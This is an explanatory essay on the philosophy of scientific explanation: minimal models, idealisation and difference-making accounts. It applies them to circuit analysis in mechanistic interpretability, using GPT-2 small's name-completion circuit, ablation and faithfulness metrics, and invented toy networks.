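# Small causal explanations and widely spread causes: minimal models, idealisation and neural network circuits

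## Difference-makers, idealisation and circuits: the ideas needed

Scientists often explain a complicated system with a small model that includes a few causes and either omits the rest or simplifies them with false assumptions. Philosophers of science call a very simple model of this kind a minimal model. Such models work well when a few causes produce most of an effect. Their value as explanations is less clear when the causes are spread across the whole system, as with human height, which depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects.

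Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does from its internal workings. They often explain a behaviour with a "circuit", a small set of the network's parts that they propose produces it. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, one of the two main kinds of part in such a model. Do those 26 heads explain why the model picks Mary, or must the explanation include all of the model's parts?

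### Causes as difference-makers

The answer depends on what counts as a cause. The philosopher James Woodward has done much to develop the interventionist account, on which X causes Y if changing X, while leaving alone everything that does not depend on X, would change Y. *Mechanisms revisited* (Woodward 2011) describes this as a difference-making conception of causation, and a factor that passes the test is a difference-maker. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down would not bring on a storm, so the needle does not cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008), theories of this kind treat causes as handles for manipulating their effects.

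Neural networks suit this account unusually well because a researcher can overwrite any number inside the network, run the same sentence again and compare the outputs, which geneticists and historians can seldom do.

What makes a difference also depends on the contrast. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that some explanations are contrastive, meaning that they tell us why one thing happened rather than another. "Why Mary rather than John?" and "Why Mary rather than 'the'?" are different questions about the same output. A part of the network that registers that a name should come next raises the scores of both names, so it makes a difference to the second question but not to the first. A model can reliably favour the right name over the other one while still giving much of the probability to other words. Over 100,000 sentences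 of this type, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

### Omission and falsehood

A small explanation leaves things out, either by abstraction or by idealisation. A physicist describing a falling ball abstracts if she doesn't mention the air, and idealises if she says, falsely, that the ball falls in a vacuum. Stuart and Kozlov (2024), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, trace this distinction to the philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones, for whom idealisation "requires the assertion of a falsehood" and abstraction only omits a truth. Sanchez Dorado, in *Abstraction as Strategy*, gives perfectly rational economic agents, infinite animal populations and frictionless planes as examples of idealisation.

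Circuits involve both abstraction and idealisation. A diagram that shows only 26 heads is an abstraction if it simply leaves out the rest of the network. To test the diagram, however, researchers run the network with the other parts frozen at some artificial value. If they then present the frozen network as a description of how the real one works, the description is false, because the other parts are active in the real network. Whether this does any harm depends on what those parts do.

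### How a transformer computes a margin

GPT-2 small, like most current language models, is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this list the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream after layer L as a running sum:

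h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

Here h_0 is the starting encoding, and each bracket holds what one layer contributes. The attention term is a sum over the layer's attention heads. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An attention head moves information between positions. For example, it can copy the name "Mary" from earlier in the sentence to the end. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the information at each position separately.

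At the final position, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits, called the margin, equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "Mary" has a margin of 3 over "John", the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", because e³ is about 20.

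The running sum lets us treat what each part writes directly towards the output as its own share of the margin. This is nearly right, although the formula leaves out a rescaling step. But later parts also read what earlier parts have written. When a researcher removes an early head, later parts may write something different, and the margin may then change by much more or much less than the head's direct contribution.

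### Circuits and ablation

A network's computation forms a graph. The nodes are the network's components, and the edges show which components feed their output to which others. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour. They choose the size of the nodes, which can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or "features", which are patterns of activity that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out.

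Researchers find or test a circuit by ablating components, which means replacing a component's output and letting the rest of the computation continue. Three kinds of replacement are common.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the usual average output of a head as a kind of constant, and its disappearance then disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task.
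- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference sentences. It erases whatever varies between those sentences and keeps whatever they share. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so that the grammar survived and the repeated name did not.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, such as the same sentence with other names in it.

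The reference sentences therefore determine the contrast. A part that only signals "a name comes next" gives the same signal in all of them, so mean ablation leaves that signal in place and the part will not show up as a cause.

Researchers can also do the experiment in reverse. They run the model on an altered sentence, restore the outputs a few components had on the original sentence, and check whether the model gives the right answer again.

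These choices affect results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. In their own tests, seemingly minor changes in method could greatly change a single circuit's scores. The ablation method can also affect which components are selected. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports notable differences between the nodes found with mean ablation and those found with zero ablation, although it studied a small model trained on one artificial dataset. A claim that a circuit accounts for a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation method used.

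### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m be the quantity of interest, usually the margin, averaged over many inputs. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's m when researchers ablate everything outside it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this into a score that others have since taken up:

F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

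m_model is the value for the intact network, m_circuit the value with only the circuit running, and m_empty the value with every component ablated. Subtracting m_empty removes whatever the network achieves without any information about the particular input. If the margin is 3 in the intact network, 2.5 with the circuit alone and 0.5 with everything ablated, then F = (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8.

F can fall below 0 or above 1, even though it looks like a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that lead readers to a wrong first reading, reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.20 and another with 3.48. The second circuit alone preferred the expected continuation more than three times as strongly as the whole model did. This can happen when components outside the circuit reduce the preference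 for the expected continuation, and a score above 1 is then a sign that the circuit leaves out components that matter. Barez and colleagues warn that a closely related ratio can take almost any value when its denominator is near zero.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) hold that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the full model. A faithful circuit may still omit some components that contribute. A circuit that includes all of them is complete, and there are two tests for completeness.

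Wang and colleagues proposed the stricter one. Choose any subset K of the circuit and remove it from both the circuit and the full model. The two should still behave alike, whatever K was. If the model copes better than the circuit, it has resources that the circuit lacks. The trouble is the number of subsets: 26 heads have about 67 million. Marks and colleagues use a single test instead. They ablate the circuit, keep everything else and compute F for what remains, which should be close to 0. This amounts to the stricter test with K set to the whole circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same pair of scores, so that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, a little confusingly, a completeness of 0. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, namely how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.)

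The whole network passes both tests trivially, as Miller and colleagues point out, so a further criterion is needed to favour simpler circuits. Minimality does this by requiring that every component in the circuit be needed. Wang and colleagues count a component as needed if removing it noticeably changes m in at least one situation, possibly with other components already removed. A backup component can therefore pass this test even if removing it from the intact network has no effect. Some researchers call this requirement sparsity, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), though others use that word for the circuit's size relative to the network.

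### Four networks with a margin of 3

To illustrate these measures with an invented example, suppose four networks have 100 parts each, and each network scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 3. Ablating every part brings the margin to 0, so F is the remaining margin divided by 3.

- In network A, three parts contribute 1 each and the other 97 contribute nothing.
- In network B, every part contributes 0.03.
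- In network C, two parts can each supply the full 3, and having both adds nothing. The other 98 are idle.
- In network D, the parts produce 3 only if all 100 are present. Otherwise they produce 0.

The table gives the margin after each experiment. Where some parts are idle, the first two columns refer to a part that is not.

| Network | Remove one part | Restore one part alone | Keep the best ten | Fewest parts with F = 1 |
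|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 100 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Network A is the case circuit researchers hope to find. Removing its parts one at a time reveals the three that matter, and those three form a faithful, complete and minimal circuit.

In network B, each removal lowers the margin by 1% of its original value. Barez and colleagues describe a common search method that drops each connection whose removal changes the metric by less than a chosen threshold. Applied to parts instead of connections, the same method with a threshold of 0.05 would discard all 100 in turn and find no cause of the behaviour. Keeping ten parts gives F = 0.1, and reaching 0.9 takes 90 of them. Ten parts still produce the right name, and even one part would do so. With ten, the margin is 0.3. A researcher who counts correct answers will call ten parts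 enough, while one who measures the margin will say that 90% of the behaviour is missing. They are explaining different contrasts: why the network picks the right name rather than the wrong one, and why its preference is strong rather than weak.

Single removals also fail on Network C, but for a different reason. Removing either working part changes nothing, so neither is a difference-maker by itself, although the pair is. A circuit with only one of them has perfect faithfulness but fails on completeness, because the rest of the network also scores 1. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same example, two identical circuits joined by an OR, to show why faithfulness is not enough.

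In network D, removing any one part eliminates the whole margin of 3, so each part appears to be responsible for all of it. The 100 individual effects add up to 300. Ten parts on their own produce none of the margin, and neither do 99. Here it is the completeness score of Marks and colleagues that misleads. A circuit of one part gets a perfect completeness score of 0, because the other 99 fail without it, even though its faithfulness is also 0.

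So "the causes are spread out" can describe at least three arrangements. The parts of network B each contribute a small share, those of network C can replace one another, and those of network D work only together. Comparing the F of a set of parts with the F of all the others helps tell these arrangements apart. In networks A and B, the two scores always add up to 1. In network C, they add up to 2 if the working parts fall on opposite sides of the split, and in network D, they add up to 0 for any split.

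Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe real circuits in similar terms, as combinations of ADDER, OR and AND gates. They argue that removing parts from an intact run finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but can miss inputs to OR gates, while restoring parts to a corrupted run finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but can miss inputs to AND gates. The first two columns of the table show why, since removal has no effect in network C and restoration has none in network D. Most existing methods rely on removal, so they are most likely to miss backups. The classification does not separate network A from network B, because both are ADDERs. Telling them apart requires knowing how evenly the parts share the margin.

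### Three meanings of "small"

People who call an explanation small may mean that it names few parts, uses few variables, or is short to write down. These properties often occur together, but an explanation can have one without the others.

The number of parts depends on how one divides the network. Marks and colleagues studied how a small language model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the feature circuits also contained coarse "error" nodes, which carry whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Marks and colleagues accept that these nodes make the comparison with neurons unfair. A more recent paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argues that neurons also yield small circuits.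 Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network. If they are right, a count of parts means little unless the unit is specified.

Length of description is different from number of parts, and it is the measure of simplicity that Miller and colleagues mention when they discuss what an ideal circuit would be. One MLP layer is a single part, but a full account of what it does may have to cover millions of weights. Network D has 100 indispensable parts, but one short sentence describes it completely.

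A variable is a quantity that can take different values and on which the outcome depends. It need not belong to any one part. No small set of parts accounts for Network B's margin, but a single variable, the sum of the 100 contributions, accounts for it exactly. The sum is short to describe in this network because all the parts count equally. If each part needed its own weight, there would still be one variable, but writing it down would take 100 numbers. The sum also passes the interventionist test, because an experimenter can halve the margin by ablating any 50 parts.

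## Accounts on which an explanation keeps only the difference-makers

We can explain network B's margin of 3 by listing its 100 small contributions or by giving the one variable that sums them. Both explanations are true, so choosing between them requires a rule about which causal details belong in an explanation. Several philosophers have proposed that an explanation should keep the factors that make a difference to the outcome and drop the others, even if they took part in producing it.

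### Strevens's procedure

Michael Strevens, a philosopher at New York University, developed one such rule in a 2008 book. He calls it the kairetic account of explanation, after the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. *Depth* (Strevens 2011), his short summary of the book, describes a good explanation as the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain, or at least highly probable.

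His procedure starts from a causal model, which is a set of true statements about the causes from which it follows that the event occurred. One then strips the model down:

1. Remove any statement that the others can do without, so that they still entail the event.
2. Replace each remaining statement with a vaguer one, as long as the vaguer one still suffices.
3. Stop before the model turns into a list of unlike cases.

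Suppose a grey 300-gram rock hits a window at 15 metres per second and the window breaks. To explain why it broke, we first drop the rock's colour. We then replace its exact mass and speed with the statement that it was heavy and fast enough to break glass of that thickness. The exact mass affects where the cracks run, but it makes no difference to whether the window breaks.

Strevens counts whatever survives this procedure as a difference-maker. His test is whether the derivation needs the factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that this differs slightly from the interventionist's test, which is whether changing the factor would change the outcome. The two tests usually give the same result, but they can differ when one cause can stand in for another, as in network C.

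The third step needs a limit, because "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" is vaguer than "a rock hit the window" and still entails that the window broke. If vagueness were all that mattered, we could keep adding alternatives until the explanation was only that something happened of a kind that breaks windows. Strevens therefore requires cohesion, which means that the different ways in which the model could be true must be neighbours in a space of possible physical processes. Rock strikes with slightly different masses are neighbours, but a rock strike and a sonic boom are not. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, adds that the whole process has to be similar, not only its start. Two launches can differ very slightly in speed, yet one projectile breaks the window by hitting it and the other by breaking the sound barrier.

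Cohesion is the most disputed part of the account. Biologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, for many pairs of species, even though lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies. Strevens replies that biologists may treat how the predators catch their prey as a black box and explain the rest, although the result is not a deep explanation by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela Potochnik objects that the biologists who use the equations seem quite content with them as they are.

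Hall would drop the appeal to physics. He suggests that two processes count as similar if grouping them helps us organise what we know about causes in the relevant field. This criterion suits neural networks better, because a researcher who calls two attention heads alike means that they perform the same computation, and usually hasn't considered the physical processes in the chip.

Even with cohesion settled, the procedure does not always give a definite answer. Strevens wants a model to be general, cohesive and accurate, but he allows a loss of accuracy for a large gain in generality. A review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises him for not saying how to measure these qualities or weigh them against one another. One would need to know both to judge a circuit that reproduces 80% of a margin with 5% of the parts.

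### Why explanations contain falsehoods

According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The standard explanation falsely assumes that the molecules are infinitely small, never collide with one another and exert no forces at a distance. Strevens argues that these assumptions do not weaken the explanation, because collisions make no difference to whether the gas conforms to the law. They change which molecule hits which part of the wall, and when. The assumptions are false only about things that his procedure would have removed from the explanation anyway.

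Strevens gives two reasons for asserting that molecules never collide rather than leaving collisions unmentioned. One is simplicity. The other is that the falsehood can be informative. Anyone who knows that molecules collide would expect the collisions to matter, so a physicist who denies them signals that they don't. Strevens extends the argument, more controversially, to economics, where he thinks human irrationality makes no difference to certain phenomena.

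This defence depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. *Idealisations in Economics*, a Crooked Timber blog post that discusses Strevens's example, points out that a factor can affect the exact value of a quantity without affecting its rough value. Collisions make no difference to whether the pressure is roughly what Boyle's law predicts. But at several hundred atmospheres, the molecules are so crowded that their size and mutual repulsion make the pressure noticeably different from the prediction. The same false assumption then concerns a difference-maker, so Strevens's defence no longer covers it.

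Idealisations differ in what they claim about the causes they omit. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, distinguishes three practices. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem they cannot yet solve and expect to restore the missing causes later. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the core causes and regard the model as finished. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several incompatible models that each capture something about the phenomenon. Strevens defends the minimalist kind. A circuit diagram could be Galilean or minimalist. Researchers who publish 26 heads may mean that they have not got to the other 118 yet, or that the other 118 do not matter. Only the second claim would be false if the omitted heads turned out to matter.

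Potochnik gives scientists more freedom to distort. On her view, they look for causal patterns, which are simple regularities in how one thing depends on another that hold across many cases, but not all. Simple patterns are useful for understanding and control, and false assumptions help scientists find them. A model may therefore misrepresent a cause that affects the particular event if that cause lies outside the pattern scientists are interested in. A small circuit could describe a real pattern in this sense even if many other components affected the margin. But nobody could then infer from the diagram that the missing components were unimportant, which is what an idealisation is supposed to convey on Strevens's account.

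Strevens's defence also assumes that one can separate a model's accurate parts from its inaccurate ones. Rice (2019) denies this in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*.

### Does more detail make an explanation better?

Many philosophers of biology hold that to explain something is to describe the mechanism that produces it, and they have tended to want more detail than Strevens does. Their standard example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The model describes ions flowing through channels in the cell's membrane that open and close as the voltage changes, but it does not specify the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver concluded that the model was only a "mechanism sketch". Elliott Sober has argued more generally that adding lower-level detail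 never harms an explanation, and that at worst the explanation "explains too much".

The encyclopedia's reply to Sober uses his own example, that smoking causes lung cancer. Tobacco smoke contains several carcinogens, and any one of them accounts for only some of the cases, whereas smoking accounts for most. So a single carcinogen is a poor substitute for the general cause. But this doesn't show that an explanation citing smoking would get worse if it also listed all the carcinogens, and Sober was defending the claim that it wouldn't.

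In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan replied to critics who took mechanists to believe that every extra detail improves a model. They deny that mechanists are committed to this, and they try to describe when a mechanistic explanation is complete. The difficulty is finding a stopping point that is not arbitrary. Most mechanists think that explaining a gas's behaviour requires an account of its molecules, not just a law relating pressure to temperature. Yet they do not usually demand the exact forces between the molecules, although those forces affect some aspects of the gas's behaviour. "Relevant detail" therefore cannot mean every detail that affects anything about the system.

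Bradley (2018), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, doubts that omitting details is a virtue in itself. People often justify an omission by saying that the event would have happened even if the details had been different. Bradley replies that they must specify what the details would have been instead. In a circuit experiment, the choice of ablation specifies this, so the same attention head can count as a detail under mean ablation and a cause under zero ablation.

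### Proportionality and conditional irrelevance

Another approach compares descriptions of the same cause at different levels of detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red, whatever the shade, and that pecks at some scarlet food. *Mental Effects* recounts that Yablo prefers "red" to "scarlet" as the explanation because redness screens off scarletness, meaning that she would still have pecked if the food had been red but not scarlet. "Coloured" would be too general, since she ignores blue food. Yablo calls a cause proportional when it is specific enough for its effect and no more specific than necessary.

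James Woodward has developed a related idea for systems with very many variables. Let L stand for a large set of detailed variables, U for a much smaller set of coarse ones, and E for the outcome. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward calls L irrelevant to E conditional on U when three things are true:

- Some interventions on L change E.
- Some interventions on U change E.
- Once an intervention has fixed U, further changes to L that are compatible with that value of U leave E as it was.

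In a gas, L contains three position and three momentum variables for every molecule, more than 10²⁴ numbers. At a fixed temperature and volume, almost every possible arrangement of the molecules gives the same pressure. The molecules cause the pressure, but once we know the temperature and volume, we don't need to know anything else about them. Which details we can leave out depends on the outcome we are explaining. To explain the specific heat of a gas (the energy needed to warm it by a degree), physicists also need quantum mechanics.

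Woodward's conclusion is weaker than Strevens's. He holds that conditional irrelevance makes it permissible to use the coarse variables, because nothing explanatory is lost, but he does not claim that the coarse explanation is better. On his account, an explanation is deeper the more questions it answers about how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argued that the most detailed explanation will then always be the deepest, because it answers every question that the coarse one answers and more. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality in response to such criticisms. He attributes our preference for coarse variables largely to human limits, since no one can measure or calculate the paths of 10²³ molecules. So Strevens would say that the sum explains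 network B better than the list of contributions does, while Woodward would accept either.

Conditional irrelevance may be too easy to satisfy. For any outcome, we could define U as "the combination of details that fixes the outcome", and the third condition would hold automatically. The sum of contributions in network B is uncomfortably close to this, because it numerically equals the margin. Woodward requires a cause to be distinct from its effect. In a footnote he also considers variables that meet his conditions but are so widely distributed that they match nothing we could measure or manipulate as a unit. He would like to require coherence too, of the kind a gas shows when a heat bath changes all its molecules together, but he admits that he cannot state this requirement precisely.

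The number of working parts in Network B is a variable that avoids the problem. We can define it without mentioning the margin, and an experimenter can set it to any value from 0 to 100. The margin is 0.03 times this number, whichever parts are working. In a real transformer, a researcher can also read or overwrite a total in the residual stream without measuring or changing each component individually.

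### Networks B, C and D

We can use these tools to ask what explains the behaviour of each invented network. Suppose we want to know why network B has a margin of at least 2.7, 90% of its actual margin. Strevens's procedure starts with 100 statements of the form "part n contributes 0.03", one for each part. If no part can contribute less than zero, we can remove any ten statements and the other 90 will still entail the outcome. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten, and no reason to prefer one over another. The second step gives a better explanation, "at least 90 parts are working", which is vaguer than any list of 90 particular parts but still entails the outcome. It covers an enormous number of cases, but they are cohesive because all the parts do the same thing.

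For the looser question of why the right name is ahead at all, the procedure leaves only "at least one part is working". To explain a margin of exactly 3, it keeps all 100 parts, or the statement that their contributions add up to 3. All these explanations are short and use one variable, but none identifies a small set of parts as responsible. A circuit diagram of network B would therefore be the wrong kind of explanation, however carefully researchers chose its parts.

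In network C, Strevens's procedure can drop either of the two interchangeable parts but not both, which leaves two rival explanations with one part each. Whether we can merge them into "at least one of the two is working" depends on how the parts work. If both copy the name from earlier in the sentence, the merged version is cohesive, because it describes one mechanism with a spare. If one copies the name and the other reaches it by ruling out the alternatives, the merged version resembles "a rock or a sonic boom", and Strevens would reject it. We would then have two small, true explanations, neither of which mentions that the network can still work without the part it names.

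The problem is worse if the second part stays inactive until the first one fails. Intuitively, the first part then explains the margin and the second does not. The kairetic account has trouble yielding this result, as the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry point out. For example, Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's reaches the same spot. If we remove the statement that Billy threw but keep the statement that Suzy did, it still follows that the bottle shatters. To keep Billy in the explanation, Strevens has to treat the two throws as different kinds of process, even if the rocks and their paths are almost identical. Hall discusses a similar case, using a diagram of five simplified neurons, and concludes that entailment by causal laws does not distinguish the actual cause from the backup. He thinks we have to look at which chain of events resembles the usual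 way such neurons make one another fire.

In network D, where the parts work only together, we cannot leave any part out of the explanation, whether we ask about the exact margin or only about which name is ahead. Even the short description "every part is working" commits us to all 100 parts. Woodward's test does yield a single variable with two values, "complete" and "incomplete", because it does not matter which parts are missing from an incomplete network. But a minimalist idealisation of network D is still impossible, because a model that left out or falsified any one part would misdescribe a difference-maker.

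### When every cause is small

Strevens's defence of idealisation works for the gas but fails for network B, although both contain a great many small causes. A physicist can ignore all the collisions in a thin gas together. In network B, we can ignore any one part but not all of them. To justify an idealisation that neglects many factors, one has to test them jointly, because showing that each is negligible is not enough.

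The simplest form of the kairetic account does not rank causes; a factor either survives the procedure or does not. All 100 parts of network B survive if the outcome is stated precisely, but if it is stated loosely, which parts survive depends on the order in which we remove them. Several philosophers have proposed a graded notion of importance, which might seem to help.

Strevens allows for degrees in two ways. He allows accuracy to be traded for generality in a model, and, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the size of a change in probability affects how good a probabilistic explanation is. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, treat proportionality as a quantity, using graphs that combine causal links with probabilities. *Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's work and allows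 a higher-level description to be partly independent of lower-level details, so that some of those details matter and others do not. Woodward suggests several ways to relax his third condition. The coarse variables might screen off the details in most cases, or they might account for most of the variance in the outcome that the details account for.

Grading the parts helps when their shares are very unequal, but not in network B, where they are all equally important. Suppose instead that the largest part supplied half the margin, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The five largest parts would then supply about 97% of the margin, and we could give a small explanation and state the size of its error.

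Woodward's proposal can succeed where grading the parts fails, because it grades variables. If network B is changed so that 50 of its parts contribute 0.02 and the other 50 contribute 0.04, the number of working parts no longer fixes the margin exactly. It remains a good guide when the working parts are chosen at random, since with 50 working the margin will usually be within about 0.1 of 1.5. It is a poor guide if someone picks the parts deliberately, because the 50 weakest give a margin of 1 and the 50 strongest a margin of 2. Woodward acknowledges that once we settle for approximate irrelevance, setting the coarse variable to a given value can have different effects depending on how we do it.

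A cause can also have a large influence and still be irrelevant to what we want to explain. In Hall's neuron example, the backup neuron's firing does not affect whether the last neuron fires, but it changes the colour of that firing from red to green. Its influence is large by any reasonable measure, but it does not explain why the last neuron fired. A score that ranked a network's components by how much they alter the output would have the same weakness unless it measured the specific feature of the output we wanted to explain.

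All these accounts are supported by their fit with explanations that scientists already accept, such as that of Boyle's law, and by judgements about invented cases. Strevens presents his account as a description of scientific practice. His reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews think that it relies too heavily on thought experiments to be one, and that it instead tells scientists how they ought to explain. On either reading it supplies a standard, but whether a given system meets that standard is an empirical question that no theory of explanation can settle. Physicists had to take measurements to learn that thin gases obey Boyle's law closely. Measurements are also needed to learn whether the shares in a trained network are equal, as in network B, or so uneven that five parts contribute nearly everything.

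## Accounts on which an explanation shows that details do not matter

Strevens and Weisberg expect a small explanatory model to describe the main difference-makers correctly, even if it is wrong about everything else. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some very simple models explain without meeting that standard. On their view, such a model explains because a separate argument shows that a class of systems will behave alike despite their differences, and that the class includes both the model and the real systems. The model can then misdescribe almost everything about any one real system.

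If Batterman and Rice are right, a small model of a neural network could explain a behaviour without naming its causes, so it would matter less that those causes are spread out. But the explanation would still need a separate argument that the omitted details do not matter. Batterman and Rice illustrate this kind of argument with a model of fluid flow and a model of sex ratios in animals.

### A fluid made of points on a grid

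Engineers describe the flow of water, oil or air with the Navier–Stokes equations, which contain quantities such as pressure and viscosity but do not mention molecules. The lattice gas automaton is a much cruder computer model of the same flows. It works like this:

1. Put point particles on a hexagonal grid and give each one of six directions of travel.
2. Move every particle one step in its direction.
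3. Where particles collide and their momenta cancel out, turn their directions by 60 degrees.
4. Repeat many times with thousands of particles, then average over patches of the grid to get the density and flow at each place.

The averages closely resemble the flow of a real fluid. When a liquid flows smoothly through a pipe, it moves fastest in the middle and hardly at all at the wall. Its speed across the pipe follows a parabola, so halfway to the wall it still has three quarters of its top speed. The lattice gas reproduces this curve, as McKenna (2021) notes in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. It does so even though, unlike any real liquid, it consists of points that can travel in only six directions.

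Batterman and Rice use renormalisation, a technique for repeatedly removing fine detail from a description, to explain why the model works anyway. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes a version for a grid of "spins", each pointing up or down. The physicist groups the spins into blocks of four, replaces each block with a single spin pointing the way most of them did (choosing at random if they tie), and shrinks the new grid to the old spacing. Five rounds reduce 1,048,576 spins to 1,024. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, even distant spins are correlated, and the procedure removes the details while preserving the large-scale behaviour.

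If physicists apply such a procedure to many different systems, some of the systems end up with the same description, which further rounds do not change. This description is called a fixed point, and the systems that reach it form a universality class. Batterman and Rice argue that the lattice gas is in the same class as real fluids. Members of this class share three features: particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and the total momentum stay constant, and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction.

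One might conclude that these three features explain the flow. Batterman and Rice reply that a list of shared features leaves three questions open:

- Why does the behaviour require these features?
- Why are all the other details irrelevant?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

They think that renormalisation answers the second question directly, because it eliminates the irrelevant details, and yields answers to the other two as a by-product. On their account, the lattice gas is explanatory because of these answers.

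### Why males are about as common as females

Their second case is the biologist R. A. Fisher's argument about why so many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. Suppose a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 800 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 40 offspring each and females average 10. A parent can therefore expect four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. If parents differ genetically in their tendency to have sons, that tendency will spread, and males will become more common.

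The advantage disappears at 50 males and 50 females, when both sexes average 16 offspring. With 80 males and 20 females, daughters bring more grandchildren than sons. Selection therefore pushes the population back towards equal numbers, whichever sex is more common.

Mating habits hardly affect this calculation. If only 10 of the 20 males find mates, those 10 average 80 offspring each and the others have none, so sons still average 40. The same reasoning therefore applies to species that pair for life and to species in which a few males father most of the young.

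The sex ratio does depend on what sons and daughters cost to raise. Batterman and Rice say the feature the populations share is "linear substitution cost", which Povich explains as sons and daughters costing the same on average. If a son costs twice as much as a daughter, the population settles at one son for every two daughters. In general, daughters make up a share C_M/(C_M + C_F) of the offspring, where C_M is the cost of a son and C_F the cost of a daughter. The calculation also assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. If brothers mated only with their own sisters, one son could father all the grandchildren, so a parent would gain nothing from having equal numbers.

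Povich points out that Batterman and Rice do not say which mathematical method replaces renormalisation in biology. But Fisher's arithmetic can largely fill that role, because in any species the males together have exactly as many offspring as the females together. We can also use it to work out which changes would take a population out of the class, something we could not learn merely by noticing that the model's prediction matched many animals.

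### Models that distort the causes themselves

The lattice gas model does get three features right. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that many models misrepresent even the difference-makers. He calls these models holistic distortions because they misrepresent the system as a whole, and their errors can't be isolated to particular parts.

One of his examples concerns eiders, sea ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. They dive most at the beginning and end of their foraging period, when the currents are strong and diving is least profitable. Biologists modelled a 372-minute tidal cycle in one-minute steps. At each step, a duck could dive, rest on the water or rest on the ice, and the biologists calculated which strategy would yield the most energy over the whole cycle. Models that included only the available time or only the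 profit from each dive fitted the ducks' behaviour less well than one that also included digestion and the tides. The strange timing turned out to be a sensible compromise between these demands.

The explanation relies on natural selection having favoured this compromise. But models of this type usually describe selection in an infinitely large population that reproduces asexually, with offspring exactly like their parents. They also treat energy as the only thing that affects survival and reproduction. Rice concludes that these models misdescribe selection, which is supposed to be the difference-maker. Strevens can defend falsehoods about irrelevant causes, but not falsehoods about the difference-maker.

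Strevens's defenders could answer that the model gets the important part right. It is wrong about how selection worked but fairly accurate about the constraints the ducks faced. The biologists took the current speeds from observation, estimated the energy costs from earlier field data, and compared three versions of the model to test which constraints mattered. Rice agrees that such a model can reveal how behaviour depends on constraints, though he insists that it distorts even the constraints. In the eider model that distortion looks mild, as in the sorting of current speeds into 13 categories.

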